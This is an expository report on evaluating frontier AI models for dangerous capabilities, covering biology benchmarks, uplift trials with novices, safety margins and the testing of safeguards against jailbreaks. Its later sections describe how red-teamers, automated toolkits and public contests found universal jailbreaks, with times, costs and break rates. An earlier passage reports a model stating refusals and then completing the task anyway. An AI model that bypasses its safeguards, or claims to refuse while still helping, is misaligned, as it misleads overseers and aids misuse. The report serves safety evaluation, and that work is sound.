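The model outscored every human expert except one who answered only two of the World Class Biology questions. Experts often answered only some of the questions, so the comparison is inexact. But the model refused so few questions that its scores are still good evidence of its knowledge.

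The comparison with other models is less certain. GPT-5.4 scored 57.2% on World Class Biology, but SecureBio had left out the roughly 16% of questions that the model refused. Its score on the whole set could have been from 48% to 64%, so GPT-5.5's 53.2% might be better or worse. Claude Opus 4 scored higher on the pathogen test, but it had refused more than 90% of the questions.

SecureBio also used two tests in which the model works as an agent. ABC-Bench has three tasks related to assembling viral DNA, and ABLE has nine tasks in which the model uses specialised biological AI tools to design proteins. GPT-5.5 beat the median expert on ABC-Bench, though it did not set a record on any task. SecureBio's *How frontier AI models perform on viral DNA assembly tasks* reports that the experts fell behind most consistently on coding, so the comparison partly measures programming skill. GPT-5.5 also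 made some simple mistakes with its tools, such as wrong indentation in a script. It might have scored higher with help from a user, who could easily correct such errors.

On ABLE, GPT-5.5 refused so often that SecureBio could conclude little. In every run of the planning task, it stated that it would not help but then offered an "alternative" plan, which earned marks because it met many of the criteria. On another task, it sometimes refused but then kept using its tools and completed some or all of the work.

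SecureBio's corrected scores leave out every run that contains a refusal statement, even when the model went on to do the task. This throws away evidence of ability, as would counting those runs as zero. Grading what the model produced and separately recording whether it refused would be better.

Three biologists also spent about 22 hours questioning the two versions. Refusals made it hard to find the limits of the models' knowledge in two of the biologists' own fields. Describing a request as harmless sometimes weakened the refusals, but SecureBio did not systematically test how far this could go. A week of access left little time for such testing, and a version trained not to refuse would have made much of it unnecessary.

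The assessment therefore gives a good estimate of GPT-5.5's knowledge but only a minimum for its ability to carry out dangerous tasks. The model's refusals made that ability harder to measure but did not reliably prevent the model from helping.

### Results that expire and safety margins

A test result can go out of date even if the model doesn't change. Someone may write a better scaffold, find a more effective training method or connect the model to a new tool. Lower prices may also make thousands of attempts affordable. A developer can retest a closed model and strengthen its safeguards, but it can't recall an open-weight model that people have already downloaded.

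Davidson and colleagues suggested a safety buffer, meaning that developers apply protections before a model reaches the level of capability they consider dangerous. It is hard to decide how large the buffer should be, especially because improvements can be combined. In their survey, training on carefully cleaned data improved performance on maths benchmarks as much as increasing training compute by a factor of more than 67. Adding a vote among many answers raised that factor to more than 2,000.

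Anthropic's 2023 policy required new tests after every fourfold increase in effective compute, which counts better algorithms as well as more computing. It also required tests every three months to catch improvements in tools and fine-tuning. The company later extended this interval to six months.

The fourfold rule would have missed many improvements to finished models, since most of the techniques in Davidson and colleagues' survey were worth more than a fourfold increase on at least one benchmark. The three-month time limit was meant to catch these improvements, but a model can improve a lot in less time than that. The co-founder of the security company Armadin told Axios that its agents surpassed every public cyber benchmark within four weeks, using extra training and human expertise.

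A margin may need to cover more than a year of progress. AISI's larger token budget raised the best models' time horizon about sevenfold, which equals about 13 months of progress at the institute's estimated doubling time of 4.7 months. A margin meant to cover six months of improvement would have been too small for a tester who had used the smaller budget. OpenAI's work on gpt-oss suggests a smaller margin could be enough, because none of the additional methods it tried for hacking raised scores by more than four percentage points.

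No single margin therefore suits every model and subject. Testers can rely less on the margin by measuring the effects of what they can already foresee, such as larger budgets and further training, and keeping the margin for methods nobody has invented yet. They should also publish the date, scaffold and budget with each result so others can judge when to repeat the test.

### Would Kimi K3.1 Pro's missing skills come back?

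Moonshot tried to make its next open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, less useful for hacking. Maier's *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (2026) reports that the company noticed the model getting better at exploiting software flaws as training continued. Moonshot traced this to security material in both the general data and the practice tasks, removed that material and kept the ordinary coding tasks. The Indian Express' *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* reports that the company did not want its open weights to extend the limits of what AI can do in cyberattacks.

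The company then compared versions trained with and without the material. Each had three attempts to build a working attack on recently disclosed flaws in widely used software. Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, gives the results:

| Model | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, with the cyberattack material | 90.5% |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash, a rival open-weight model | 85.7% |
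| Kimi K3.1 Pro, as released | 81% |
| Kimi K3, its predecessor | 33.3% |

The removal lowered the model's score by 9.5 percentage points, only about a sixth of the improvement it would otherwise have made over Kimi K3. The released model is still far better at this than its predecessor.

Extra attempts might close the gap without retraining. If all the tasks were equally hard and each attempt independent, a model that solves 81% within three attempts would reach 90.5% with four or five. Real tasks vary in difficulty, and the released model may be unable to solve some of them however often it tries, so it would probably need more attempts than that.

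Further training is the more serious test. The weights became public in early November 2026, and Metro Libre's *Moonshot AI publica los pesos abiertos de Kimi K3.1 Pro* reports that the licence allows users to modify and fine-tune the model. The password experiments do not settle whether the lost skill would return, because the models in them still had the hidden skill. Kimi may never have learned some of what Moonshot removed, and a user would then have to teach it to the model.

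The gpt-oss study gives some reason to expect the gap to last, since further training hardly improved that model's hacking. But gpt-oss failed mainly at general agent work, which Kimi K3.1 Pro does much better. The same study found that cutting biology-related data by about half had no clear effect on biology scores. Kimi kept its general coding ability, and much security material is public, so a well-equipped user could probably close much of the gap. The removal may still hinder people who can only use the model as released.

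Moonshot could have measured this by retraining the released version on security work and reporting how much effort it took to get back to 90.5%. That would have been a better guide to what a determined user can do than the 81% score.

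## Measuring how much a model helps a person do harm

Testers start from a threat model because even a full account of what Kimi K3.1 Pro can do would not show how much it helps any particular attacker.

### Dividing a harm into steps

Zhang recommends describing the attacker before any test begins, using six attributes: technical sophistication, knowledge of the field, organisational capacity, infrastructure, money and time. Researchers in medicine and economics do something similar when they register an analysis plan before seeing the data.

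Testers can then divide the harm into steps and ask what stops each kind of attacker now. This is a deliberately schematic example for a known biological weapon:

| Step | For a lone novice | For a trained biologist | Possible test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plan the work | often a barrier | seldom a barrier | experts grade plans that people write with and without a model |
| Obtain the materials | often a barrier | sometimes a barrier | a model tries to design DNA that gets past suppliers' screening |
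| Do the laboratory work | often a barrier | seldom a barrier | people attempt harmless versions of the work in a laboratory |
| Find out why something failed | usually a barrier | sometimes a barrier | troubleshooting questions, such as the Virology Capabilities Test |
| Turn the product into a weapon | usually a barrier | usually a barrier | specialists question the model and rate its help |

The middle columns are rough judgements for illustration. A real threat model would give evidence for them and include other attackers, such as a state programme that could get past most of these steps without AI.

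The tests in the last column can change while the steps stay the same. When Anthropic drops its unreliable DNA-screening test, attackers will still need to get materials, so the company will need a new test for that step but won't have to rethink the whole assessment.

Threat models for novel weapons include further steps, such as using specialist biology software, which normally takes expertise. *Can LLM Agents Select and Engage with Biological Tools?* (Lee, Worland and colleagues, 2026) tested seven models on this step for RAND. Many scored around 80% at choosing software for a stated function, but all did worse when the question described a realistic design problem. Giving the models more biological detail, to imitate a more knowledgeable user, did not reliably improve the results. When the software changes, testers can write new tasks and still test whether a non-specialist could use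 it with a model's help.

Experts disagree about how high some of the barriers are. Many argue that novices lack tacit knowledge, the skill that people acquire through practice and find hard to write down. In *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, Jia, Bostock and Mak (2026) object that the term covers very different skills. They estimate that basic manual techniques take days to learn with supervision and weeks without it, while learning to diagnose undocumented failures takes years. They believe the simplest route to misuse requires only the basic skills. Their view rests largely on the experience of scientists at one organisation, SecureBio, but a trial can check part of it.

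### Marginal risk and the choice of comparison

To put a number on marginal risk, Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Human-AI Safety*, propose measuring uplift as a ratio:

$$U = \frac{\text{performance of people with the model}}{\text{performance of people without it}}$$

A ratio of 1 means the model makes no difference, and a ratio of 5 means people succeed five times as often with it as without it. The ratio is easy to compare across tasks, but it doesn't show how common success is. Rises from 1% to 5% and from 10% to 50% both give a ratio of 5, yet among 100 people the first adds four successes and the second adds 40. Testers should publish both success rates along with the ratio.

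If nobody succeeds without the model, the ratio is infinite. Vaccaro and colleagues would treat this as a warning that the model has made a previously impossible task possible. In a small trial, a zero could also occur by chance. If 2% of people can do a task unaided, there is a 22% chance that none of 75 people will succeed.

They also recommend testing the model alone on the same tasks. Otherwise testers can't tell whether people worked productively with the model or just copied its answers.

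The result depends on which existing tools the comparison group may use. Comparison with a group that has no AI shows what AI in general adds, which matters to a government preparing for attacks. Comparison with a group that has last year's model shows what the new release adds, which matters more to a developer deciding whether to release it. Using only the second comparison could hide a gradual increase in danger. If each of five releases made success 20% more likely than the one before, no single comparison would look alarming, but success would be about 2.5 times (1.2⁵) as likely after the fifth release as before the first.

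### How an uplift trial works

The 153-person laboratory trial mentioned earlier shows the main choices in designing an uplift trial. Active Site, a nonprofit that studies AI in biology, ran it in Massachusetts from June to August 2025. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the results.

The researchers recruited adults from the Boston area who had at most two weeks of hands-on experience with the relevant laboratory methods. Most were undergraduates, and half studied a biological subject, so they were probably better prepared for laboratory work than the average member of the public.

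An independent statistician randomly assigned 77 people to a group with AI models and 76 to a group with only the internet. Random assignment matters because people who choose to use a model may also be more able or more motivated than those who don't. The staff who graded the samples did not know which group each came from.

The internet group could use search engines, online textbooks and YouTube, and could read discussion forums but not post on them. The researchers blocked AI tools, including the AI summaries in search results. The other group had the same resources plus the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with their safety classifiers turned off. Everyone had four hours of training in using AI before the assignment.

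Participants then had 39 four-hour sessions, or 156 hours, in a fully equipped laboratory. They received safety training but no technical instruction, and had to choose materials from a list that included irrelevant ones. The five tasks together resembled the work of making a virus from its genetic sequence. Before the trial, the researchers registered the main outcome as completing three core tasks: growing human cells, assembling DNA and producing a harmless virus.

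The number of participants determines the trial's statistical power, which is the chance of detecting an effect of a given size if it exists. A standard approximation for the number of people needed in each group is:

$$n = \frac{(z_\alpha + z_\beta)^2 \, [p_1(1-p_1) + p_2(1-p_2)]}{(p_2 - p_1)^2}$$

Here $p_1$ and $p_2$ are the success rates without and with the model. For a one-sided test at the 5% level with 90% power, $z_\alpha$ is 1.645 and $z_\beta$ is 1.28. The researchers had assumed success rates of 18.8% and 40.4%. With those rates, the formula gives 72 people per group, close to their target of about 75.

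The tasks were much harder than Hong and colleagues had expected, and only 6.6% of the internet group completed all three. Detecting a doubling of that rate with 90% power would have taken about 350 people per group. They estimate that their trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success, and a 73% chance of detecting a tripling.

### What the laboratory trial found

Four of the 77 people with access to models completed the core tasks (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without (6.6%). The ratio of the two rates is 0.79, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62, so the data are compatible with anything from a large reduction in novices' chances to more than a doubling.

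A fivefold increase, however, is well outside the interval. Vaccaro and colleagues give fivefold as an example of the smallest uplift that a safety trial should be designed to detect. By that standard, the result is reassuring about the models of mid-2025. It is much less reassuring for anyone who would worry about a doubling, which could matter a great deal if many people were attempting the harm.

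Vaccaro and colleagues also recommend an equivalence test when a trial finds no significant difference. Researchers decide in advance how much uplift would be acceptable, then check whether the data rule out anything larger. Ruling out larger uplift gives a developer evidence for its claim of safety, whereas a trial can easily find no significant difference just because it was too small.

The models may have helped with individual tasks. In the group with models, 68.8% succeeded at growing cells, compared with 55.3% in the other group, but the difference narrowly missed statistical significance (P = 0.059). Among people who attended at least 35 sessions, the rates were 79.7% and 62.5%, a statistically significant difference. That comparison is less reliable because having a model could affect who keeps attending.

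After seeing how few people had finished, the researchers combined the data from all the tasks. They estimated that models would make success on a typical task of this kind 1.42 times as likely, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. The group with models was also ahead at 21 of the 22 stages the researchers tracked. This is weaker evidence than 21 independent results would be, because the same people passed through successive stages and an early lead would carry over to later ones. Still, the models probably helped people get started and make progress, even if few finished.

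The results partly support Jia and colleagues. More than half of the internet group learned to grow human cells without a teacher, a task the trial's designers had expected to be difficult. But very few novices in either group could complete all the core tasks in eight weeks, even with the equipment and materials supplied.

### What the computer-based study found

Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, gave 57 novices eight sets of computer-based biology tasks, with up to 13 hours for the longest. Novices with access to models could use several at once, including o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and, later in the study, Claude Opus 4. (The lead author is not the Zhang who proposed the six attributes of attackers.)

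In one part of the study, forty-seven people with scientific or technical backgrounds and programming experience did the long coding tasks, and the researchers randomly assigned them to work with or without models. In the other part, ten others from subjects such as English and philosophy answered written and multiple-choice questions over two months, alternating between working with and without models in a fixed order. Alternating controls for differences in ability, but the results for those questions come from only ten people.

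Zhang and colleagues report the 95% interval for the 4.16 figure, 2.63 to 6.87, as an interval for an odds ratio, though reviews usually quote the figure as "4.16 times as accurate". Odds compare successes with failures, so an accuracy of 20% means odds of 1 to 4. The study's adjusted accuracy rose from about 5% to just over 17%, making it about three and a half times as high. This is still a large effect, and even the lower end of the odds ratio's interval is well above 1.

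| Task set | With models | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Virology Capabilities Test | 27.7% | 5.1% |
| Human Pathogen Capabilities Test | 41.3% | 10.4% |
| One DNA task from ABC-Bench | 77.8% | 16.7% |
| Long-Form Virology | 53.4% | 58.2% |

Novices with models also beat experts without them on three of the four task sets that had expert results. The exception in the table, Long-Form Virology, may reflect how the researchers ran it. They gave every participant the paper the task was based on, so the models had less to add. They also accidentally left out part of the instructions, which makes the result hard to interpret in either direction.

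### Why both results can be right

The laboratory trial counted people who finished a long series of steps, while the computer-based study mostly counted correct answers. A large improvement at one step can be hard to detect in the number of people who finish. Suppose a job requires a plan and two hands-on steps, and a novice has a 20% chance of getting the plan right and a 30% chance of completing each hands-on step. The chance of finishing is 0.2 × 0.3 × 0.3, or 1.8%. A model that triples the chance of a correct plan raises this to 5.4%. In groups of 77, one or two people would finish without the model and about four with it, a difference that the trial would usually miss.

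Laboratory work also depends on skills that are hard to learn from text. Both groups in the laboratory trial rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model, perhaps because a video can show how to handle equipment or what healthy cells look like. Safeguards cannot explain the smaller effect in the laboratory, because Active Site had access to models without the classifiers. The computer-based study kept the ordinary safeguards on, yet 89.6% of the people with models showed no sign of difficulty getting past them.

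Results from the UK's AISI fit the same pattern for planning. Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK’s AISI finds* reports that AI made non-experts almost five times as likely to write a feasible protocol for recreating a virus as they were with the internet alone.

Lack of hands-on skill is only part of the explanation. In *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026) used the trial's chat transcripts and laboratory notebooks to study the DNA task. Before doing any laboratory work, participants had to choose which of the supplied pieces to join and how. This choice needs only a computer, so a model should be able to help.

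The original analysis counted 56 people in the group with models as having requested the right materials. Only 12 of them succeeded, which suggested that most had failed in the lab work. But many had also requested wrong materials and, according to their notebooks, used them. By the new count, only 29 people had both materials and a method that could have worked, and all 12 successes were among these 29. Their success rate was 41%, compared with the 21% implied by the original count.

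The 41% may be too high for novices in general, because those who chose correctly may also have been better at laboratory work. Even so, many participants failed before their manual skills could matter, and the transcripts show that models often gave them wrong advice. Joe Torres, one of the trial's researchers, says in the Hindustan Times article *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism* that the models' answers often "looked plausible but were wrong".

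A user's background may determine whether such mistakes do damage. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review of the field, suggests that people with basic university training in biology could gain more than novices, because they ask more precise questions and can judge the answers. Hong and colleagues found no clear sign that prior experience changed the effect of having a model, but they could check this only for the cell-growing task, and all their participants had little experience.

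### Trials are slower than releases

METR (2026) published one researcher's lessons from helping to run the laboratory trial. A team of four spent more than a year setting it up, and developers launched four leading models during the trial. Participants got GPT-5 about two weeks before the end and Claude Opus 4.1 four days before the end. The results appeared six months later and cover a changing mixture of models that developers had by then surpassed.

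Some of those results are already out of date. Rodriguez and colleagues report that 2026 models avoid several of the mistakes that held participants back and handle badly written questions much better. They expect a new trial could find more uplift.

The comparison group's tools change too. Active Site had to block AI summaries to create an internet without AI, but few people now search the web without them. Allowing the summaries would be more realistic, but it could make uplift appear to shrink while the danger grew. If success rose from 5% to 15% in the internet group and from 20% to 30% in the group with models, the ratio would fall from 4 to 2, although more people in both groups could do the task. Every trial could show both changes if it kept one group without AI and added another with the tools people ordinarily use at the time.

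The METR researcher proposes running trials about twice a year and using cheaper tests for the releases in between. The laboratory trial cost $1.9 million, compared with an estimated $2.9 million for the LAB-Bench question set and $0.4 million for the Virology Capabilities Test. Much of a trial's cost is fixed, so testing several models in one trial lowers the cost per model. The main shortage is of people who can run such studies.

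This schedule suits closed models because a developer can strengthen their safeguards if a trial finds unexpected uplift a few months after release. The trial for an open-weight model would have to take place before release.

Smaller trials would be quicker, but they detect only very large effects. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025) describes a pilot with employees of Los Alamos National Laboratory, and notes that even such studies can take months to plan and run. Hong and colleagues count the pilot among earlier hands-on studies with ten or fewer people. If four out of five people succeeded with a model and one out of five succeeded without it, an ordinary one-sided test would give P = 0.10, which is not statistically significant.

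Pooling many small trials would increase statistical power. But if each trial used a newer model, the pooled result would be an average across old and new models, while a release decision depends on the newest. Recording how far each person gets would help more, because people who don't finish would also provide useful data. The METR researcher also suggests that a continuous trial, with new participants joining as new models appear, could be worthwhile when decisions require constant evidence.

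The laboratory trial tested lone novices doing established work, so other threat models need different trials. Anthropic's CB-2 threshold, for example, concerns well-resourced teams developing novel weapons. A trial of such teams would have to recruit scarce experts and define success at something nobody has done before. It would also be more hazardous, because the participants might discover something dangerous.

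### Expert forecasts

Asking experts to predict uplift is much faster than measuring it. In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues asked 77 people to predict the laboratory trial's main result before it was known. The group included biosecurity experts, virologists and "superforecasters", people with a record of accurate predictions on many subjects.

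| Median prediction or result | Internet only | With models |
|---|---|---|
| Virologists | 30% | 40% |
| Superforecasters | 8% | 16% |
| All forecasters | 12% | 27% |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

The virologists were furthest off, perhaps because experts forget how hard their work is for beginners. The superforecasters were close for the internet group but still expected the models to double the success rate. Chance does not fully explain their error, since four successes out of 77 are compatible with a true rate of at most about 13%. With only one trial, it isn't clear whether superforecasters are better at predicting such results or just happened to give lower numbers.

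Forecasts can also connect a trial's result to the risk of actual harm. The median forecaster initially gave a 0.3% chance of a human-caused outbreak in 2028 with at least 100,000 deaths or $1 trillion in damage. The median rose to 0.7% when forecasters were told to imagine a repeat trial in which 25% of participants succeeded with models and 5% without. These are opinions about a very rare event, but they suggest how much a developer or government might reasonably revise its estimate of the risk after such a trial.

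After learning the real result, forecasters expected a repeat trial to find a 7% success rate with models in 2026 and 11% in 2030. Those predictions could be far too low if models' better advice matters as much as Rodriguez and colleagues suspect. Forecasts help researchers choose which trials to run and decide beforehand what a result would mean, but forecasts of uplift have been too inaccurate to replace the trials.

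### Can a cheap test predict uplift?

Vaccaro and colleagues propose predicting uplift from benchmark scores with a regression, a formula that researchers fit to past results:

$$U \approx \beta_1 B_1 + \beta_2 B_2 + \dots + \beta_k B_k$$

Each $B$ is a model's score on one benchmark, and each $\beta$ is a weight fitted to the uplift measured in earlier trials. A developer could then estimate a new model's uplift within days and run a human trial only if the estimate was worrying.

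Predicting uplift from benchmark scores is difficult because there are so few trials. A formula with five benchmarks needs at least five trial results to set the weights, and more to test its predictions. At two trials a year, with one model in each, it would take two and a half years before any testing of the formula could begin. The formula would then have to predict uplift for models stronger than any in the trials, possibly from benchmarks that had since become saturated. Using fewer benchmarks and including several models in each trial would make this easier.

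So far, the direct evidence on whether benchmark scores predict uplift is discouraging. Active Site chose its models because they did well on biology benchmarks, including the Virology Capabilities Test, but they produced no significant uplift on the core tasks. This shows that a model's ability to outscore experts on a test is a poor guide to how much a novice will achieve with it in a laboratory. Benchmark scores and uplift may still be related, because a single trial can't show whether models with higher scores give more uplift than models with lower ones.

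The computer-based study shows that a model's own score can be a poor guide to how well people score with its help, even on the same questions. On a molecular biology test, models alone scored 49%, but novices using models scored only 25%. On the human pathogen test, both scored 41%. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard academic questions, novices using models scored 28% and the average model scored 11%, though some participants had found questions from that exam online.

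A cheap test is more likely to predict uplift if it measures a step at which people in a trial failed. Choosing DNA pieces is a good candidate. Testers could give each new model the questions that novices asked in 2025, including the badly written ones, and check its advice against the known answer.

The trial data allow a rough prediction. In the group with models, 60 people got as far as requesting materials for the DNA task. If all of them had chosen the right materials and 41% had then succeeded, there would have been about 25 successes instead of 12, and the group's success rate on the task would have risen from 16% to 32%. This estimate is generous because it assumes that people who chose wrongly were as good at laboratory work as those who chose correctly. A repeat trial with current models could test it. If far fewer people succeeded despite correct advice, testers would know that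 a good score on choosing materials predicts little, and that they should look for the main barrier later in the work.

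## Testing safeguards against attackers who adapt

A human trial shows how much a model could help someone do harm, but the help an attacker gets also depends on the model's safeguards. Tests of those safeguards go out of date differently from capability tests, because a developer can block an attack within days of learning about it, and attackers can then invent another.

### Why a list of known attacks goes stale

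The simplest safeguard test is a fixed list of harmful requests, many of them disguised in ways that have worked on earlier models. Testers send each request and report the break rate, the share of attempts that obtain harmful help. Rerunning the list takes little effort, and every model is tested against the same attacks.

Once developers know the attacks on the list, or the tricks they use, they can train a model to refuse those requests and adjust its filters to catch them. Suppose an old model gave harmful help in response to 40% of the attacks on the list and 40% of newly invented ones. Its successor might do so for 2% of the attacks on the list and 35% of new ones. Testing on the list alone would show a twentyfold improvement, even though new attacks work almost as often as before.

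In June 2026, Amazon researchers reported a way around the safeguards of Claude Fable 5. Anthropic trained a new filter that blocks the technique in over 99% of cases, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). That figure shows that the filter works against the reported technique, but it doesn't measure how often Fable would resist an unreported one.

A list can also become saturated, so that the best models fail on almost none of its prompts. Scale AI, which sells this kind of testing, sent 1,849 cyber misuse prompts to six models in September 2026. *How to Red Team an AI Model for Cyber Misuse* (Oathout, Rodriguez and Masciangioli, 2026) reports break rates of 44% for the weakest model, which was open-weight, and under 1% for the two best. The list exposes weak safeguards, but each of the two best models failed on at most 18 prompts, and an attacker who can write new prompts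 might still get past either.

Old lists of jailbreaks remain useful as regression tests, which check that repaired weaknesses have not come back. Before releasing Astra, OpenAI checked that its safeguards still covered the jailbreaks from earlier rounds of testing. It also used its latest attack programs to look for new ones.

Testers can cover new attacks by reusing a procedure instead of a fixed list of attacks. They give attackers a set budget of time and money and let them change their approach as they see how the model responds. Attackers' tools and skills also improve over time, so the same people should attack an older model for comparison.

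### The UK institute's five steps

The UK AI Security Institute's *Principles for safeguard evaluation* recommends a process that developers can repeat for any model:

1. **State the requirements.** The developer turns its policies into claims that someone can test. "Users may not carry out cyberattacks with the model" becomes "safeguards must prevent users from carrying out cyberattacks with the model". The developer also says which attackers it has in mind and what it assumes about them.
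2. **Describe the safeguards.** Some stop a person who has access to the model from getting harmful help, some keep dangerous people from getting access, and some keep the other protections working over time.
3. **Collect evidence that they work.** This can include red-teaming, fixed tests and automated attacks, on the whole system or on its parts. Outsiders should gather some of the evidence or check what the developer has gathered.
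4. **Plan regular reassessment.** Safeguards that were good enough at release may fail when new jailbreaks appear.
5. **Decide whether the evidence and the plan are enough.** The developer explains why its safeguards meet the requirements and will continue to meet them, and shows this argument to outsiders for criticism.

None of the steps depends on a particular model or attack, so the process should remain usable as both change. But it sets no minimum standard, so a developer could write a weak requirement in step 1 and then easily satisfy the other four.

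### From attacker effort to misuse prevented

To set a pass mark, a developer needs to know how much harm its safeguards prevent. The UK AI Security Institute's *Making safeguard evaluations actionable* uses a hypothetical developer to show one way to estimate this. Red-teamers measure how much effort it takes to get past the safeguards, testing the parts separately if the whole system is too complex to test at once. The developer then combines their results with capability tests and a threat model to estimate how many attackers the extra effort would deter.

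As a simplified example with invented numbers, suppose 1,000 people a year would attempt some harm, and the unprotected model would raise each person's chance of success from 1% to 3%. The model would then add 20 successes a year. If defeating its safeguards takes so much effort that 90% of these people give up on using it, the model adds only two. If someone then publishes a jailbreak that takes ten minutes to apply, and only 20% give up, the model adds 16.

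The red-team result is the best-supported number in such a calculation. The other inputs, such as how many people would attempt the harm and how soon they would give up, are largely guesses. The estimate can still help compare two sets of safeguards under the same guesses, and it shows how much a single published jailbreak can matter. The institute therefore wants developers to keep measuring after release, for instance by paying outsiders who report jailbreaks, and to strengthen the safeguards or change how they offer the model if the estimated risk becomes too high.

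### How much effort recent safeguards have taken

By late 2025, AISI had found a universal jailbreak, a technique that works on a wide range of harmful requests, in every system whose safeguards it had tested. Whether experts can break a model is therefore no longer a useful measure, but the time AISI's experts need differs between models. The first two results below are AISI's own, and the other two come from the think tank CNAS (2026), which collected figures on AISI's later tests.

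| Model | Time needed | What the experts found |
|---|---|---|
| A leading model from 2024–25 | 10 minutes | a universal jailbreak for biology, using a publicly known weakness |
| A leading model released six months later | over 7 hours | a universal jailbreak for biology, using a new technique |
| GPT-5.5, April 2026 | within 6 hours | a universal jailbreak |
| Claude Fable 5, 2026 | hours, then days | a jailbreak for single exchanges, later extended to longer agent tasks |

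The time rose about fortyfold between the first two models. AISI links the improvement to extra layers of protection, such as better safety training, live monitoring, and finding and fixing universal jailbreaks faster.

Progress may have continued despite the result for GPT-5.5. CNAS reports that an automated technique published by early 2026 made jailbreaks easier to find, so experts may have achieved more per hour in April 2026 than a year earlier. Testers could check this by using the new tools on the older models.

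Safeguards also vary in strength within and between models. AISI often found it much easier to get help with other kinds of misuse than with biological misuse, and open-weight models remained particularly hard to protect. In data from a public contest, differences in capability accounted for only about 10% of the variation in resistance to attack, so a developer can't assume that its next model will be harder to break because it is more capable.

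Anthropic says that testers spent thousands of hours attacking Fable's safeguards before launch and found no universal jailbreak. That is compatible with the result in the table if AISI's jailbreak worked on too few kinds of request to meet the definition of universal.

The nonprofit FAR.AI measures an attacker's effort in dollars. Its *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) describes a toolkit that automatically recombines the building blocks of known jailbreaks. FAR.AI tested four models with it and estimated what an attacker would have to spend to find a universal jailbreak, meaning one that works on more than three-quarters of the harmful requests in a field. For Grok 4.5, $24 was enough in cyber and $58 was enough in every field tested. For Gemini 3.1 Pro, the estimate was under $300. The toolkit found no universal jailbreak for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, and FAR.AI estimates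 that finding one this way would cost more than $14,000.

Developers can prepare for the building blocks because they are known, so this test may become outdated too. FAR.AI keeps some attacks secret and plans to update the rest. It also warns that a good result does not certify a model as secure. For some models, an expert found about ten times as many universal jailbreaks as the low-effort attacker in the headline figures.

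An attacker can choose the model that is easiest to break, so strong safeguards on Fable do little to stop someone who can get the same help from Grok. Those safeguards still matter for anything that only Fable can do.

### Public contests as a source of new attacks

The testing company Gray Swan gets its new attacks from the public. Since September 2024, it has held 19 contests in which people try to break models without knowing which ones they are attacking, and it has paid over $1 million in prizes. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* publishes results from the contests and from the company's own benchmarks, which its researchers run on new releases. Gray Swan keeps the benchmark items private so that they stay out of training data.

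By early December 2026, the tracker had reports on 78 models, 54 of which had results for the biology and chemistry safeguard tests. GPT-6.2 Astra had a break rate of 2.9% for biology and 1.4% for chemistry, compared with 6.2% and 5.7% for Gemini 4 Neon.

A prompt sent to a closed model passes through the developer's computers, so keeping test items private depends partly on what the developer does with the prompts it receives. New contests help because they keep supplying attacks that no developer has seen.

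The contest of 16 to 27 November 2026 drew 4,508 people, who sent 5.7 million messages to 26 models. They broke the models 157,308 times, or in 2.8% of messages. Among the 24 models that Gray Swan ranked, the rate ranged from 0.3% for GPT-6.1 Terra to 11.4% for Nemotron 3.5 Super VL. The 5.7 million messages can't be compared with Gray Swan's total of 8.5 million, which covers all 19 contests and counts conversations, each of which can contain many messages.

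Counting every message as an attempt lowers the measured break rate. If an attacker spends nine messages setting up the attack and succeeds on the tenth, the break rate for that conversation is 10%, even though the attacker got what they wanted.

A contest is good for comparing models because they face the same contestants over the same few days. Comparing one contest with the next is harder, since the contestants, their tools and the requests may have changed. Gray Swan could make this easier by including the same few older models in every contest. Contestants may differ from real attackers, who might know less about jailbreaks but more about biology or hacking.

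### What repeated attempts add

An attacker who makes $n$ independent attempts has a $1 - (1 - p)^n$ chance of succeeding at least once, where $p$ is now the break rate. The same formula applies to repeated attempts at a hacking task.

| Break rate per attempt | 25 attempts | 100 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3% (the lowest in the November contest) | 7% | 26% |
| 2.8% (the average) | 51% | 94% |
| 11.4% (the highest) | 95% | over 99.9% |

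A break rate of 2.8% sounds low, but if attempts are independent, an attacker has an even chance of success after 25 of them.

Real attempts are not independent, and attackers differ in skill. Suppose 10% of attackers succeed on 28% of their attempts and the rest never succeed. The average success rate per attempt is still 2.8%. But after 25 attempts, almost all the skilled attackers have succeeded, so the chance that a randomly chosen attacker has succeeded is about 10%, not the 51% the formula gives. The formula overestimates the danger from a typical attacker and badly underestimates the danger from a skilled one.

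Contest participants sent an average of about 1,260 messages each. If each message had an independent 2.8% chance of breaking a model, almost anyone who sent that many would have succeeded at least once, yet 74% of participants never did. Many of them may have sent only a few messages, but differences in skill are probably part of the explanation.

Learning has a different effect. Suppose an attacker's chance of success is 1% on the first attempt and rises by 0.15 percentage points with each further attempt. Over 25 attempts, the average is 2.8%, and the chance of at least one success is again about 51%. But an attacker who fails all 25 has an 82% chance of succeeding at least once in the next 25, while the simple formula still gives 51%.

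Account bans cut short an attacker's series of attempts. However, once an attacker finds a universal jailbreak, they can reuse or share it, so later attempts may succeed almost every time.

Publishing the share of attackers who succeed within 1, 10, 100 and 1,000 attempts would therefore be more informative than publishing a single average. Readers could see how much persistence helps and whether a few experts account for most of the successful attacks.

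### Why attack success rates are hard to compare

Researchers often call the break rate the attack success rate. Two rates are comparable only if the attackers had similar goals and budgets and the testers judged success in the same way. The tests above differ on all three:

| Test | Attackers | What the result measures |
|---|---|---|
| AISI | experts | hours to find a jailbreak that works across many requests |
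| FAR.AI | an automated toolkit | dollars to find a jailbreak that works on over three-quarters of requests in a field |
| Gray Swan contest | members of the public | share of messages that produce a break |
| Scale AI | a fixed set of prompts | share of prompts that produce an offensive answer specific enough to act on |

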